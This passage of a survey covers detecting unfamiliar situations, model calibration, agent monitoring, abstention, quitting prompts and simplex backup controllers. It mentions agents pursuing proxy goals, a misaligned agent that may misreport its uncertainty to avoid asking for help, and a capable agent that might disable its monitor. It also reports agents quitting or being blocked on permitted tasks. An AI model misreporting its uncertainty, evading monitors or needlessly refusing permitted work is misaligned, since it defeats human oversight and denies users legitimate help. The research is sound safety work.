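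*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 ways of deciding when to ask for help across 19 simulated environments, including grid mazes, video games and robot-arm tasks. No method came first in more than three environments, and asking at random again did surprisingly well. Scores based on the agent's outputs significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in ten environments. The team also trained controllers directly on the test conditions. In 15 environments, controllers given the raw observations did better than those given only the agent's features or action probabilities.

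Developers can choose a threshold without seeing the test conditions by using a method from the same study. They train a deliberately weak agent on a few of the training levels, let the fully trained agent act as its mentor, and keep the threshold that works best for the pair. Methods tuned this way performed best in 14 of the 19 environments. However, this procedure simulates an agent that lacks skill rather than one with the wrong goal. The study's version of CoinRun also tested lost skill, since its new levels were harder but did not change the coin's position.

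An agent's own features can be a useful basis for detection. *InFeR* (2025) built a detector into the policy of a robot that had learned to navigate from demonstrations. It outperformed separate detectors that try to reproduce the camera image and treat a bad reproduction as a sign of novelty. Those detectors struggled to notice a blocked path when the scene had few visual features. A robot cannot learn to navigate without representing free space and obstacles, so its features are likely to register a blocked path. The CoinRun agent could learn its task without representing the coin, so its features may not register a change in the coin's position.

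### Detectors that measure the wrong thing

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that these problems have no simple fix. A designer wants to know whether an input comes from a different distribution, but output scores measure whether the network is unsure which known label to choose, and distance scores measure whether the input produces unusual features. Both can miss an unfamiliar vase if the network confidently gives it a known label and its features resemble those of the training data.

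Some of their evidence comes from the output scores of 14 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. With thresholds that wrongly flagged 5% of familiar images, the scores missed more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average. In the base-rate example above, that would mean fewer than 40 genuine alarms alongside 4,995 false ones. Familiar photographs that showed several objects also produced high uncertainty.

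To test distance scores, the team trained a small network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. They measured detection by *AUROC*, here the chance that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher score than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537. The network had not been trained to tell cats from dogs, so it gave them very similar features.

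Even when the features distinguish unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones, a detector may not use the right ones. Li and colleagues improved the Mahalanobis score by over ten percentage points on average by keeping only the most useful combinations of features. But they needed the unfamiliar images to choose those combinations, and a choice that suited one set of images made detection worse on others.

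They also examine several proposed remedies:

- **Ensembles.** Networks disagree because limited training data leave several answers open. As familiar data accumulate, the networks converge, and disagreement becomes a weaker sign of unfamiliar inputs.
- **An extra "anything else" class.** The team trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of anything else. It recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar but not hamsters or mice, which look more like porcupines.
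- **Training for low confidence on unusual images.** This improved detection on most tests of new categories, but reduced accuracy by more than ten percentage points on altered images of known categories.
- **Larger models.** These learn more of the relevant features, but only slowly. With the largest model they tested, even a classifier trained on both familiar and unfamiliar images left an error of over 5%.

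Modelling the training data directly and flagging improbable inputs has a different problem, because the least probable inputs are not always the most likely to be unfamiliar. In an example from Li and colleagues, familiar inputs are numbers that follow a bell curve centred on 0, and unfamiliar ones follow an equally wide curve centred on 2. Under a perfect model of the familiar numbers, −3 is much less probable than 2, so this method would flag −3 first. Yet −3 almost certainly belongs to the familiar curve, while 2 is about seven times as probable under the unfamiliar curve as under the familiar one.

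Their objection applies most strongly to detectors that are supposed to catch anything new. Some of these scores still do well when inputs differ greatly from the training data, and a designer who knows what to expect can train a detector for it. Li and colleagues also note that developers usually want a network to ignore many changes, such as different lighting. A robot that handles a new mug correctly should not stop for it, so it needs a detector for changes that matter to the task. In the vase example, building such a detector already requires some idea of what people value.

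### Limits on learning from familiar data alone

The theory also rules out a universal detector. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked when an algorithm that sees only familiar data can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs, and they extended their results in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024). Let α now stand for the share of inputs after training that are unfamiliar. A rule *h* that classifies familiar inputs and flags unfamiliar ones has the expected error

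*R*(*h*) = (1 − α) *R*in(*h*) + α *R*out(*h*)

where *R*in is its average error on familiar inputs and *R*out its average error on unfamiliar ones. Detection is *learnable* over a set of possible situations if some algorithm's error approaches the best achievable as its training data grow, at a rate that holds for every situation in the set.

One obstacle is that familiar and unfamiliar situations can overlap. Suppose plain white mugs appear in 20% of familiar pictures and 50% of pictures from some unfamiliar source, and that a fraction α of the pictures an agent sees come from that source. Accepting the mug pictures leads to missed detections at a rate of 0.5α, while flagging them leads to false alarms at a rate of 0.2(1 − α). Accepting is better if α is below 2/7, or about 29%, and flagging is better above that. Familiar pictures contain no information about α, so collecting more of them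 cannot show which rule is better. Fang and colleagues prove that detection is therefore not learnable over the set of all possible situations, except in trivial cases.

Even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap, detection with standard fully connected networks is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels has about 10²⁹⁵⁹² possible values, so the guarantee is of little practical use. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) relaxes the definition of learnability by letting the amount of data needed depend on the situation, but detection can still be unlearnable when the inputs don't overlap.

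The positive results depend on restricting the inputs the detector may meet. If there are finitely many possible familiar distributions and the range of inputs is bounded, detection is learnable exactly when each familiar distribution has a single rule that comes close to the lowest possible error both on the familiar inputs and on every kind of unfamiliar input that might accompany them. Fang and colleagues say this supports detecting images that differ clearly from the training data in both content and style, and they conclude that different settings need different detectors. These are worst-case theorems, so they don't show that a particular detector will fail in a particular kitchen, but a vase among familiar mugs doesn't differ from them that clearly in both content and style.

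### Confidence in language models

Developers of language models often cannot measure how far an input is from the training data, because the data are enormous and usually secret. Plaut suggests using the model's uncertainty as a substitute. A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers it gives a probability of 80% are right 80% of the time.

In *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024) tested 14 chat models on five sets of multiple-choice questions. They recorded the probability each model assigned to the letter of its answer. Most models were clearly overconfident, and the more accurate models were no better calibrated.

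A model's confidence can be too high and still help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If a model gives 90% to every right answer and 80% to every wrong one, it is miscalibrated, but a threshold of 85% separates the two perfectly. The AUROC column below therefore gives the chance that the model assigned a higher probability to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one.

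| Model | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29.1% | 51.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | 58.3% | 69.4% |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 67.2% | 59.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.4% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.6% | 85.5% |

Across all 14 models, the correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.83, although SOLAR was fairly accurate and still had uninformative confidence. Plaut and colleagues needed only 20 questions with known answers to choose a useful threshold for each model.

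A later version of the study covers 15 models. In his summary, Plaut also compares chat models with *base models*, which have had no fine-tuning. Earlier work had found base models well calibrated, and their confidence, like that of chat models, predicts correctness. He concludes that chat training distorts a model's information about its uncertainty but doesn't erase it.

Newer studies also find poor calibration. *Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025) reports persistent problems, particularly on questions about people. *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* (Bittel) describes an experiment in which four chatbots estimated how well they would do at tasks such as answering trivia questions and predicting American football results. Both the chatbots and the human participants tended to overestimate themselves. A model's stated confidence is different from its internal probabilities, so those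 probabilities could still be informative.

The models in the table are now several generations old, and picking a letter is much simpler than carrying out a long task. Also, a model's confidence may show whether it is likely to achieve its goal, but not whether it has the right goal. The CoinRun agent's action probabilities had the same limitation.

### Monitoring agents during a task

Recent work on language-model agents looks for signs of failure across whole runs. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) examines *silent failures*, in which an agent misses its goal without an error message or a crash. The agents handled requests from simulated airline and shop customers. At each turn, a monitor compared the agent's internal activity with its activity in successful runs.

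The study separates *omissions*, where the agent stops while it could still reach the goal, from *harmful actions*, which make the goal impossible to reach. To find the decisive harmful action, the researchers replayed each run and looked for the first database change after which the correct actions could no longer produce the right result. For an omission, they used the point where the agent transferred the customer to a human or last used a tool.

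Distance from successful runs was a usable sign of failure, but it was harder to test fairly whether a method could identify when a run had gone wrong. The step labelled as the error usually came near the end, so a simple rule that picks a late step can score well without examining what the agent did. Timing matters for safety because a monitor must react before a harmful step to prevent it.

*Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) presents OAT, a method that also learns from successful runs and then picks out the steps that contributed to a failure. It learned from single agents using tools and was tested on teams of agents, where it matched or beat competing methods. It was 4 to 35 times as fast as asking a language model to find the fault. The paper suggests that OAT transfers to teams because successful runs share features such as coherent reasoning and steady progress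 towards the goal.

*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) reports that detectors that learn the range of familiar inputs tend to memorise the training tasks, while those trained on labelled examples of unfamiliar inputs transfer poorly to other kinds of change. The paper instead proposes detecting unfamiliar situations from the robot policy's own representation of how far the task has advanced, which requires no unfamiliar examples.

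Monitoring progress is a sensible way to catch an agent that gets stuck. It is less helpful against competent failure, because an agent skilfully pursuing a proxy goal may still reason coherently and advance steadily. A progress monitor would probably have flagged the CoinRun agent when it got stuck at the wall, but not when it ran past the coin.

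## Abstaining, quitting and asking for help

An agent that notices something unfamiliar still has to decide what to do. *Abstention* means declining to answer or act, with or without handing the decision to someone else. The coffee robot abstains if it holds its arm still, gives up on the coffee or asks its owner about the vase.

### When to abstain

Suppose acting brings a gain if the agent is right and a loss if it is wrong, while abstaining brings 0. If *p* is the chance of being right, acting is worth *p* × gain − (1 − *p*) × loss on average. This is above 0 when

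*p* > loss / (gain + loss)

If a good cup of coffee is worth 1 and a mistake is worth -9, the robot should act only when its chance of being right exceeds 9/10.

Abstaining can be worth more or less than 0. If it is worth *a*, the threshold becomes (*a* + loss) / (gain + loss). For example, a robot that becomes unsure while pouring boiling water may flood the worktop if it stops moving. If that outcome is worth −5, the threshold falls from 0.9 to 0.4, and the robot should often keep pouring.

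A *risk-coverage curve* shows the effect of different thresholds. *Coverage* is the share of cases in which the agent acts, and *risk* is the share of those cases in which it is wrong. Suppose the robot faces 100 tasks. Its confidence is 98% on 50 of them, 95% on 40 and 60% on 10, and it is right exactly that often.

| Lowest confidence at which it acts | Coverage | Mistakes | Risk | Total score |
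|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 50% | 1 | 2% | 40 |
| 95% | 90% | 3 | 3.3% | 60 |
| 60% | 100% | 7 | 7% | 30 |

A threshold of 90% gives the middle row, which has the highest score. Now suppose the robot moves to kitchens with vases. Its confidence stays the same, but it is right in only 80% of the 90 tasks it accepts. It scores 72 − 9 × 18 = −90, whereas abstaining every time would have scored 0. A stricter threshold might not help, because the cases where the robot is most confident may no longer be the safest.

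The rule also fails if the agent has the wrong value for the loss. A robot with a proxy goal that ignores vases would assign a loss of 0 to breaking one. Its threshold would then also be 0, so it would act however unsure it was. An agent's own estimates can therefore stop it from doing what it considers a mistake, but somebody else has to make sure that it considers breaking a vase a mistake.

### Heaven or Hell

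In general, an agent can't safely learn from experience how bad its mistakes are. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) shows why with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". The agent starts with two possible actions. One leads to Heaven, where it gets a reward of 1 at every later step, and the other leads to Hell, where it gets 0 and can never leave. Nothing distinguishes the two actions in advance, so the agent has to guess, and it can only find out which action is wrong by taking one.

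Most learning theory avoids the problem by assuming that every error is recoverable. Some proofs assume that the agent returns to the start at intervals, and others that it can get from any state to any other. Another approach compares the agent only with the best possible behaviour from wherever it has ended up. By that standard, an agent trapped where every action is equally bad is performing perfectly.

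Safe learning therefore requires an extra source of information or protection. Plaut and co-authors proved one guarantee for agents that can ask a mentor and another for agents that can only abstain.

### Learning with a mentor

In the mentor version, the agent starts with no knowledge of its environment. At each step it observes its *state*, a list of *n* numbers describing its situation, and it may ask the mentor to show what they would do there. It never observes a reward. Its *regret* is the mentor's expected total reward from the same starting point, minus the agent's. Plaut and colleagues want both regret and the number of requests to grow more slowly than the number of steps, *T*. The agent would then perform nearly as well as the mentor while asking less and less often.

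Their main assumption, *local generalization*, is that advice for one state is nearly as good in similar states. Let μ(*s*, *a*) be the chance of avoiding catastrophe when the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, and let *m*(*s*) be the mentor's action there. For some constant *K* and any two states *s* and *s*′:

|μ(*s*, *m*(*s*)) − μ(*s*, *m*(*s*′))| ≤ *K* × distance between *s* and *s*′

If *K* is 0.1 and the agent borrows advice from a state 0.05 away, the chance of avoiding catastrophe changes by at most 0.005. At each step, the agent does the following:

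1. An ordinary learning algorithm, trained on the mentor's earlier answers, proposes an action.
2. The agent searches the unfamiliar states it has already asked about for the nearest one where the mentor chose that same action.
3. If that state is within a distance ε, the agent takes the proposed action. Occasionally it also asks the mentor at random, to give the learning algorithm more examples.
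4. If no such state is close enough, the agent asks the mentor, copies the answer and remembers it.

The proof bounds both the number of errors and the size of each. Only a limited number of the learning algorithm's proposals differ from what the mentor would do. When the agent acts on one of these, it is within ε of a state where the mentor did choose that action, so the error adds at most *K*ε to the risk. The number of requests for help is also limited, because each answer covers the states around it and eventually most of the agent's surroundings are covered. A larger ε means fewer requests but allows worse errors.

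Avoiding catastrophe does not usually guarantee a high reward, since a robot that never moves will avoid most catastrophes. But this agent receives no information about which outcomes are catastrophic, so its guarantee has to hold for every definition of catastrophe that satisfies the assumption. It can achieve that only by reaching much the same states as the mentor and acting similarly in them, so it earns a similar reward. So the coffee robot's owner never has to state the value of *w*, because the mentor's actions already reflect it.

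Earlier work on asking a mentor mostly guaranteed only safety, or assumed a finite number of states so that the agent could eventually ask about all of them. Plaut and colleagues allow infinitely many states, but their upper limit on the share of steps where the agent asks for help shrinks slowly when a state takes many numbers to describe. The limit is roughly proportional to *T* to the power −1/(2*n* + 2), where *T* is the number of steps and *n* is how many numbers describe a state. The table ignores constant factors.

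| Numbers describing a state | Requests over a million steps | Steps until requests fall to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% of steps | 10⁸ |
| 10 | 53% of steps | 10⁴⁴ |
| 100 | 93% of steps | 10⁴⁰⁴ |

These are worst-case limits, and Plaut and colleagues expect that starting the agent with recorded examples could improve them considerably. They say the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

The agent also has to measure the distance between states perfectly, which they compare to having a perfect OOD detector. The measure must also capture the differences that matter. They give the example of spots on an X-ray, where 3 mm and 3.1 mm normally carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk did jump at 3 mm, a good measure would have to treat those two spots as far apart. Likewise, the coffee robot needs a measure that counts one vase as a large change. The detectors researchers tried in CoinRun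 had no such measure for a moved coin. Real agents may also lack a mentor who can answer before every risky movement, and they seldom observe everything relevant about their situation.

### Learning without a mentor

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) replaces the mentor with a safe option to do nothing. The agent already has a policy that works in familiar conditions. In each new situation, it either *commits* (follows that policy) or abstains and earns 0. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount.

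In one model of abstaining, unfamiliarity is the distance *d* from one completely familiar situation, where committing earns a positive reward. The reward for committing is assumed to change by at most *K* per unit of distance, so the agent can't lose more than *Kd*. Abstaining reveals nothing about what committing would have earned, so the agent has to commit sometimes to learn.

Liaw and Plaut prove that some caution is necessary. If extremely unfamiliar situations are common enough to make the average distance infinite, an agent that always commits on its first step can have infinite expected regret. Many standard algorithms do something similar by trying every action at least once.

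They also prove that caution is sometimes not enough. Suppose the agent faces *T* situations, all at a distance of *T*. In one possible world, committing always earns 1, and in another it always earns 1 − *KT*. The agent cannot tell which world it is in without committing. A single commitment loses about *KT* in the bad world, and never committing gives up *T* in the good one. Whatever the agent does, its regret grows in proportion to *T* in at least one of the two worlds.

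Their algorithm therefore explores only where the worst possible mistake is tolerable. It sets a trusted region of radius ln *T* around the familiar situation, where *T* is the number of steps, and divides the region into small boxes. In each box, the agent commits until it has high confidence from the results that committing there does harm, and from then on it abstains in that box. It always abstains outside the region. Over a million steps, the radius is about 14. If *K* is 1, the worst mistake loses about 14, which is small compared with a million chances to gain up to 1.

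For any fixed distribution of situations, the algorithm's regret grows more slowly than *T*, but only slightly more slowly if situations take many numbers to describe or often fall outside the trusted region. The region's radius sets the *S* used earlier, because the agent never uses its skill outside the region, even where that skill would still work.

The guarantee depends on several conditions that real agents often fail to meet:

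- Abstaining must always be safe, which is not true of a car in a traffic lane or a robot with a kettle in mid-pour.
- Each situation must be independent of the ones before it. A robot's next situation depends largely on its last movement.
- The reward must change gradually with distance, but a centimetre can separate missing a vase from breaking it.
- After committing, the agent must observe how good the outcome was. A coffee robot would need somebody to tell it that the broken vase mattered.

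Liaw and Plaut also point out that in their model, a long enough run of later gains can make up for any mistake. This may be acceptable for replaceable vases, but it is a poor model of a fatal accident.

### Questions that have no good answer

Such distances are rarely available for language models, where researchers mostly test whether the model abstains when it should. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets of questions that a model should not answer definitively. Some questions had no known answer, and others left out necessary details, made a false assumption, called for a subjective judgement or depended on outdated information.

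Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning made abstention 24% worse on average, even in mathematics and science, which this training covers. A likely reason is that such training usually doesn't reward a justified "I don't know". The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the size of the effect may have changed.

Failure to recognise bad questions is only part of the problem. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones, yet often fail to abstain on the unsolvable ones. Nguyen and colleagues found a similar pattern in their ten models.

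A system can use such signals to stop a model while it is still reasoning. In *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), Davidov, Cohen and colleagues trained a small network to read a language model's internal activity and estimate, after each piece of text, the chance that the final answer would be right. The model stops when that estimate falls below the value of abstaining. This is the threshold rule with a gain of 1 and a loss of 0.

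Two small models were tested on OlympiadBench, a set of hard mathematics problems. When the method abstained on 90% of attempts, the remaining answers were much more accurate than with no abstention.

| Model | No abstention | Best alternative method | Stopping during reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 | 16% | 34% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5 | 43% | 75% | 91% |

Davidov and colleagues prove that their rule never lowers the expected reward if the estimates are perfect. It can still do worse than a rule that waits until a fixed point to decide, because a line of reasoning that looks hopeless sometimes recovers. Agents can also recover. In a study by Rahman and colleagues, agents repairing software usually solved the task despite an early mistake.

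These results are more encouraging for answering questions than for taking actions, because stopping a calculation partway leaves nothing half done in the world. The estimate, like other confidence scores, also predicts only success at whatever the training rewarded.

### Agents that can quit

*Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language-model agents behave more safely when their instructions allow them to quit. The tests used ToolEmu, in which a language model simulates the results of an agent's actions. Its 144 tasks involve tools such as bank accounts, medical records and door locks. The users mean no harm but leave out important details, and the simulator makes trouble more likely.

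The team ran 12 models with three prompts. The basic prompt did not mention quitting, and the simple prompt allowed the agent to quit at any time. The detailed prompt required it to quit if it could not rule out harm from any of its possible next actions, or if it lacked the information to act safely, but not to quit if it had a safe option or could safely find out more. A researcher who knew nothing about ToolEmu or the experiment wrote the detailed instructions.

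In one task, a user asked the agent to withdraw all their Bitcoin to an address saved in a note, but the note contained two addresses. With the basic prompt, the agent sent the money to the first one. With the simple prompt, it recognised the ambiguity but sent the money anyway. With the detailed prompt, it stopped and asked which address the user wanted.

Another language model scored every run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. The detailed prompt raised safety by 0.40 on average and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. The simple prompt raised safety by 0.17 and lowered helpfulness by about 0.01. The effect of the detailed prompt varied greatly between models.

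| Model | Safety, basic → detailed | Helpfulness, basic → detailed | Tasks quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 | 12% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.88 → 1.30 | 1.05 → 0.92 | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 → 0.41 | 0.78 → 0.81 | 0% |

The average loss of helpfulness is small partly because some models hardly ever quit. The six proprietary models gained 0.64 in safety but lost about 0.10 in helpfulness, while the six openly available ones gained about 0.15 in safety and became slightly more helpful.

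The safety score also favors quitting almost automatically, since an agent that takes no risky action gets the full 3 points. If Claude 4 Sonnet had immediately quit a random 72% of tasks and handled the rest as before, it would have averaged about 2.45, more than its actual score. GPT-5 scored 2.11, above the 1.93 expected from random quitting. The helpfulness scores are better evidence that agents chose sensibly when to quit, although the grader gave some credit for clearly explaining why a task could not go ahead.

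Plaut, who supervised the study, notes that the detailed prompt both tells the agent to be careful and allows it to quit, so the experiment cannot show which of the two improved safety. He plans to add a prompt that asks for safety without mentioning quitting, and he wants to see the result tested on other benchmarks.

Even so, the difference between the simple and detailed prompts is consistent with what Bonagiri and colleagues call a "compulsion to act", in which agents try to complete a task unless firmly told otherwise. The agents in *Agent Meltdowns* showed a similar tendency when errors blocked their tasks.

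### Pausing before a particular action

Quitting abandons the whole task, which is often unnecessary. In *Designing for Doubt*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) propose *informed abstention*, in which the agent pauses before an action, says what is missing and takes a specific step to resolve it. They describe three kinds of gap that should trigger a pause.

| Gap | Example | What the agent should do |
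|---|---|---|
| Missing details | The user says "give Sarah a bonus" without saying which Sarah or how much | Ask for exactly those details |
| Unconfirmed state | A web page does not show whether a payment went through | Check once, then continue or hand over |
| Missing authority | The next step would make a binding commitment that the user has not approved | Explain the consequences and ask for approval |

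The trigger is what the action requires, rather than the model's confidence. A payroll tool needs an employee number however confident the model is about which Sarah the user means, and software outside the model can block the call until the number is supplied. In a preliminary test with 144 scenarios and seven families of models, such software blocked 87.5% to 91% of hazardous actions. Usability on tasks the agent had permission to do was between 75% and 92%, so the protection noticeably interfered with permitted tasks.

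This approach avoids the need to detect unfamiliarity in general, but it works only for gaps somebody has anticipated. For example, an agent asked to fetch coffee won't notice that the request doesn't mention avoiding a vase in its path, unless someone has made obstacles a required field.

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian argue that current evaluations make agents too ready to proceed. They point out that AgentBench, a common test, checks only the final state of a database, so an agent that guesses a record number correctly scores the same as one that verified it. Some tests of web agents give zero both to an agent that abstains and to one that leaks the user's credit card details. Careless scoring can also reward inaction. On another test, an agent that always gave an empty response scored 38%, more than GPT-4o.

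Microsoft published Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* as a draft in September 2026. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft ranks human control above completing a task, and a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that Microsoft intends the 37-page draft to guide model development from 2027. *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the company is asking for feedback on the draft.

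The rule addresses the kind of obstacle that set off unsafe behaviour in *Agent Meltdowns*. If training followed the draft, admitting failure would count as correct behaviour. Microsoft has not yet trained models on it, so nobody knows how well they would follow it in situations unlike their training. It would also do little to stop a robot from breaking the vase when no stated rule forbids that.

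### Objections

People may receive more requests for help than they can answer. Plaut accepts that asking for help becomes impractical when there are too many agents for each supervisor, but he argues that nobody should deploy agents in high-stakes settings without at least partial supervision. Agents that ask only when unsure also need much less attention than agents that people watch constantly, and they can act cautiously while they wait. The San Francisco power cut shows the weakness of this reply, because requests from Waymo's cars came faster than its staff could answer them.

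Companies may also deploy agents that rarely ask questions, because customers prefer them. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian note that companies often judge agents by how many tasks they complete and how few exchanges they need, and both measures penalize justified questions. In the earlier example of 100 tasks, the robot that always acts completes 93 correctly, and the one that abstains on the ten doubtful tasks completes 87. A company that counts only completed tasks will choose the first robot, even though its mistakes reduce its total score to half the second robot's. Counting harmful errors separately would correct this if those errors cost the company money or it had some other reason to care about them. Plaut expects commercial pressure to continue, which is one reason he studies agents that have to be cautious without help.

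An agent with the wrong goal may have no reason to ask for help. Plaut agrees that such an agent might misreport its uncertainty and avoid asking. He wants training to produce agents that are uncertain about their objective, because such agents benefit from asking. He does not intend his approach to catch misaligned agents after deployment.

Suppose the coffee robot assigns a 30% probability to its owner minding if it sweeps the vase aside. Sweeping it aside gives a reward of 1 if the owner does not mind and −9 if they do, so the expected reward is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 9 = −2. Doing nothing gives 0. If asking reduces the reward by 0.1 and the robot then makes coffee only if the owner does not mind, the expected reward is 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6, so the robot should ask. If it instead assigns a 0% probability to the owner minding, the expected reward is 1 for sweeping the vase aside and only 0.9 for asking,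 so it will not ask even if the owner does mind.

The reply therefore depends on training that keeps the agent uncertain about things its training never tested. Ordinary training doesn't encourage this uncertainty, since a robot on a bare worktop gets the same reward whether it is uncertain or not. Requests for help that don't depend on the agent's judgement, such as those triggered by random checks or by software that blocks certain actions, avoid this difficulty as long as the agent cannot get round them.

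## Backup controllers and conservative policies

Instead of relying on an agent to ask for help, designers can hand control to a simpler program before the agent gets into trouble, make the agent plan as if everything unknown were disastrous, or keep its behaviour close to that of someone they trust.

### Handing control to a simpler program

The *simplex architecture* pairs a capable controller that engineers can't fully verify with a simple one that they can. In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains the idea with a sorting program. A fast, unverified program sorts a list, and a small verified program checks whether the result is in order. If the answer is wrong or late, a slow but verified program sorts the list instead, so the final result is correct however bad the fast program is.

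Engineers often cannot check whether a command to a physical machine is correct, but they may be able to check whether the machine could still recover after executing it. Sha's rule is to reject any command that might lead to instability and accept all others. The Boeing 777 follows a similar principle. Its main flight software is new and complex, its backup uses control laws from the older 747, and the aircraft should stay within the conditions the backup can handle.

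Let *x*′ be the state that a monitor predicts the machine will reach if it obeys the learned controller's next command. Let *B* be the set of states from which the backup can bring the machine back without harm. The switching condition is:

if *x*′ is in *B*, obey the learned controller; otherwise, hand over to the backup

Suppose the coffee robot's arm is moving towards a vase at 0.5 metres a second, and its brake slows it by 1 metre a second every second. The arm needs 0.5² / (2 × 1) = 0.125 metres, or 12.5 cm, to stop. The monitor checks every tenth of a second, and the arm travels 5 cm between checks.

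| Distance to vase now | Distance at next check | Could it still stop then? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cm | 15 cm | Yes | Let the learned controller continue |
| 15 cm | 10 cm | No | Brake now |

A monitor that used only the current state would let the arm continue at 15 cm, and by the next check it would be too late to brake. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, note that guaranteeing stability requires predicting future states. They left this prediction out of their own test, in which a neural network balanced an upright pendulum, because computing time was limited and their estimate of *B* was already cautious. When a strong push made the network destabilise the pendulum, the monitor switched to the backup, which steadied it. The network regained control only once the pendulum was well inside *B*, which stopped the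 two controllers from alternating rapidly.

According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), the backup only has to maintain or recover safety. It doesn't have to do the learned controller's job, so a coffee robot's backup could simply brake. This helps with the problem that reaching a safe state often takes skill, because a separate program handles stopping and the monitor activates it while it can still stop the robot safely.

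### A delivery robot that must stay on the pavement

In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) built a simplex system for a wheeled delivery robot that had to stay within 1 metre of its planned path. The system had two backup controllers, both versions of a simple path-following program. One could recover from more positions, and the other recovered faster.

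Before the robot drove, the team calculated which combinations of sideways error and heading each backup could recover from, separately for different curves in the path. This took about 100 minutes for each version of the program. While the robot drove, the monitor used only the results for the curves just ahead. A single region safe for every curve would have been smaller, so the monitor would have interrupted the main controller more often.

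The team then reversed the main controller's steering. In 4,000 simulated runs that used the same equations as the safety calculation, the robot never strayed more than 0.98 metres, even though the monitor predicted only one control step (0.05 seconds) ahead. The same monitor failed badly once the wheels could slip. The table gives the largest distance from a circular path in any set-up.

| How far ahead the monitor predicted | Simulation with wheel slip and sensor noise | Real robot |
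|---|---|---|
| 0.05 seconds | 3.28 m | 11.44 m |
| 0.25 seconds | 1.22 m | 2.31 m |
| 0.5 seconds | 0.81 m | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 seconds | 0.47 m | 0.68 m |

Finally, a neural network trained on recordings of a human driver drove the robot along a real urban route, with the monitor predicting 0.6 seconds ahead. In three runs, the backups intervened about once per run, for at most 1.05 seconds, and the robot stayed within 0.41 metres of its path. The monitor's checks took an average of 0.028 milliseconds of each 50-millisecond control step.

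Three runs is a small sample, and the proof covers only the simplified equations. On the real robot, safety depended on a prediction time the team chose by testing. Jäger and colleagues hope to replace this tuning by including wheel slip and motor delays in the calculation.

Unlike the detectors that failed in CoinRun, a simplex monitor does not need to recognise an unfamiliar situation. It checks whether the machine is heading towards an unsafe state, so it works the same way whether the network is confused, overconfident or skilfully pursuing a proxy goal. But designers have to specify the unsafe states in advance, and the sensors have to detect them. The monitor would not stop an agent that runs past the coin, because the agent never enters a state listed as unsafe.

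The method also needs a model of what each command will do. Jäger and colleagues described their robot's error with two numbers, but modeling a kitchen would take far more. For an agent that operates software, the closest equivalent may be to allow only commands that another program can undo. A capable agent might also try to disable the monitor, so the two must be well separated. Nesti and colleagues ran the neural network and the safety software in isolated parts of the same computer.

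### Planning as if the unknown were disastrous

*Offline reinforcement learning* trains an agent entirely from records of past behaviour, without letting it try anything out. One approach is to learn a model of the world from the records and then plan in that model. Such a planner tends to favour actions whose results the model overestimates. Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, proposed to prevent this by making the model pessimistic:

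1. Learn from the records what each action does in each state.
2. Label each pair of state and action as known or unknown. In the theory, a pair is known only if the model's prediction is guaranteed to be close to the truth. In practice, the team trained four models and labelled a pair unknown if any two of them disagreed by more than a threshold.
3. Change the model so that every unknown pair leads to a state called HALT, which the agent can never leave and where it loses κ at every step.
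4. Plan in the changed model.

Suppose the coffee robot's records contain no movements across one corner of the worktop, where a vase now stands. Its learned model wrongly predicts that the arm can pass freely there. Coffee is worth 1, κ is 1, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9. If the robot enters HALT after one step, it loses 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + … = 9.

| Plan | Value in the ordinary model | Value in the pessimistic model |
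|---|---|---|
| Reach across the corner, coffee after 2 steps | 0.81 | −9 |
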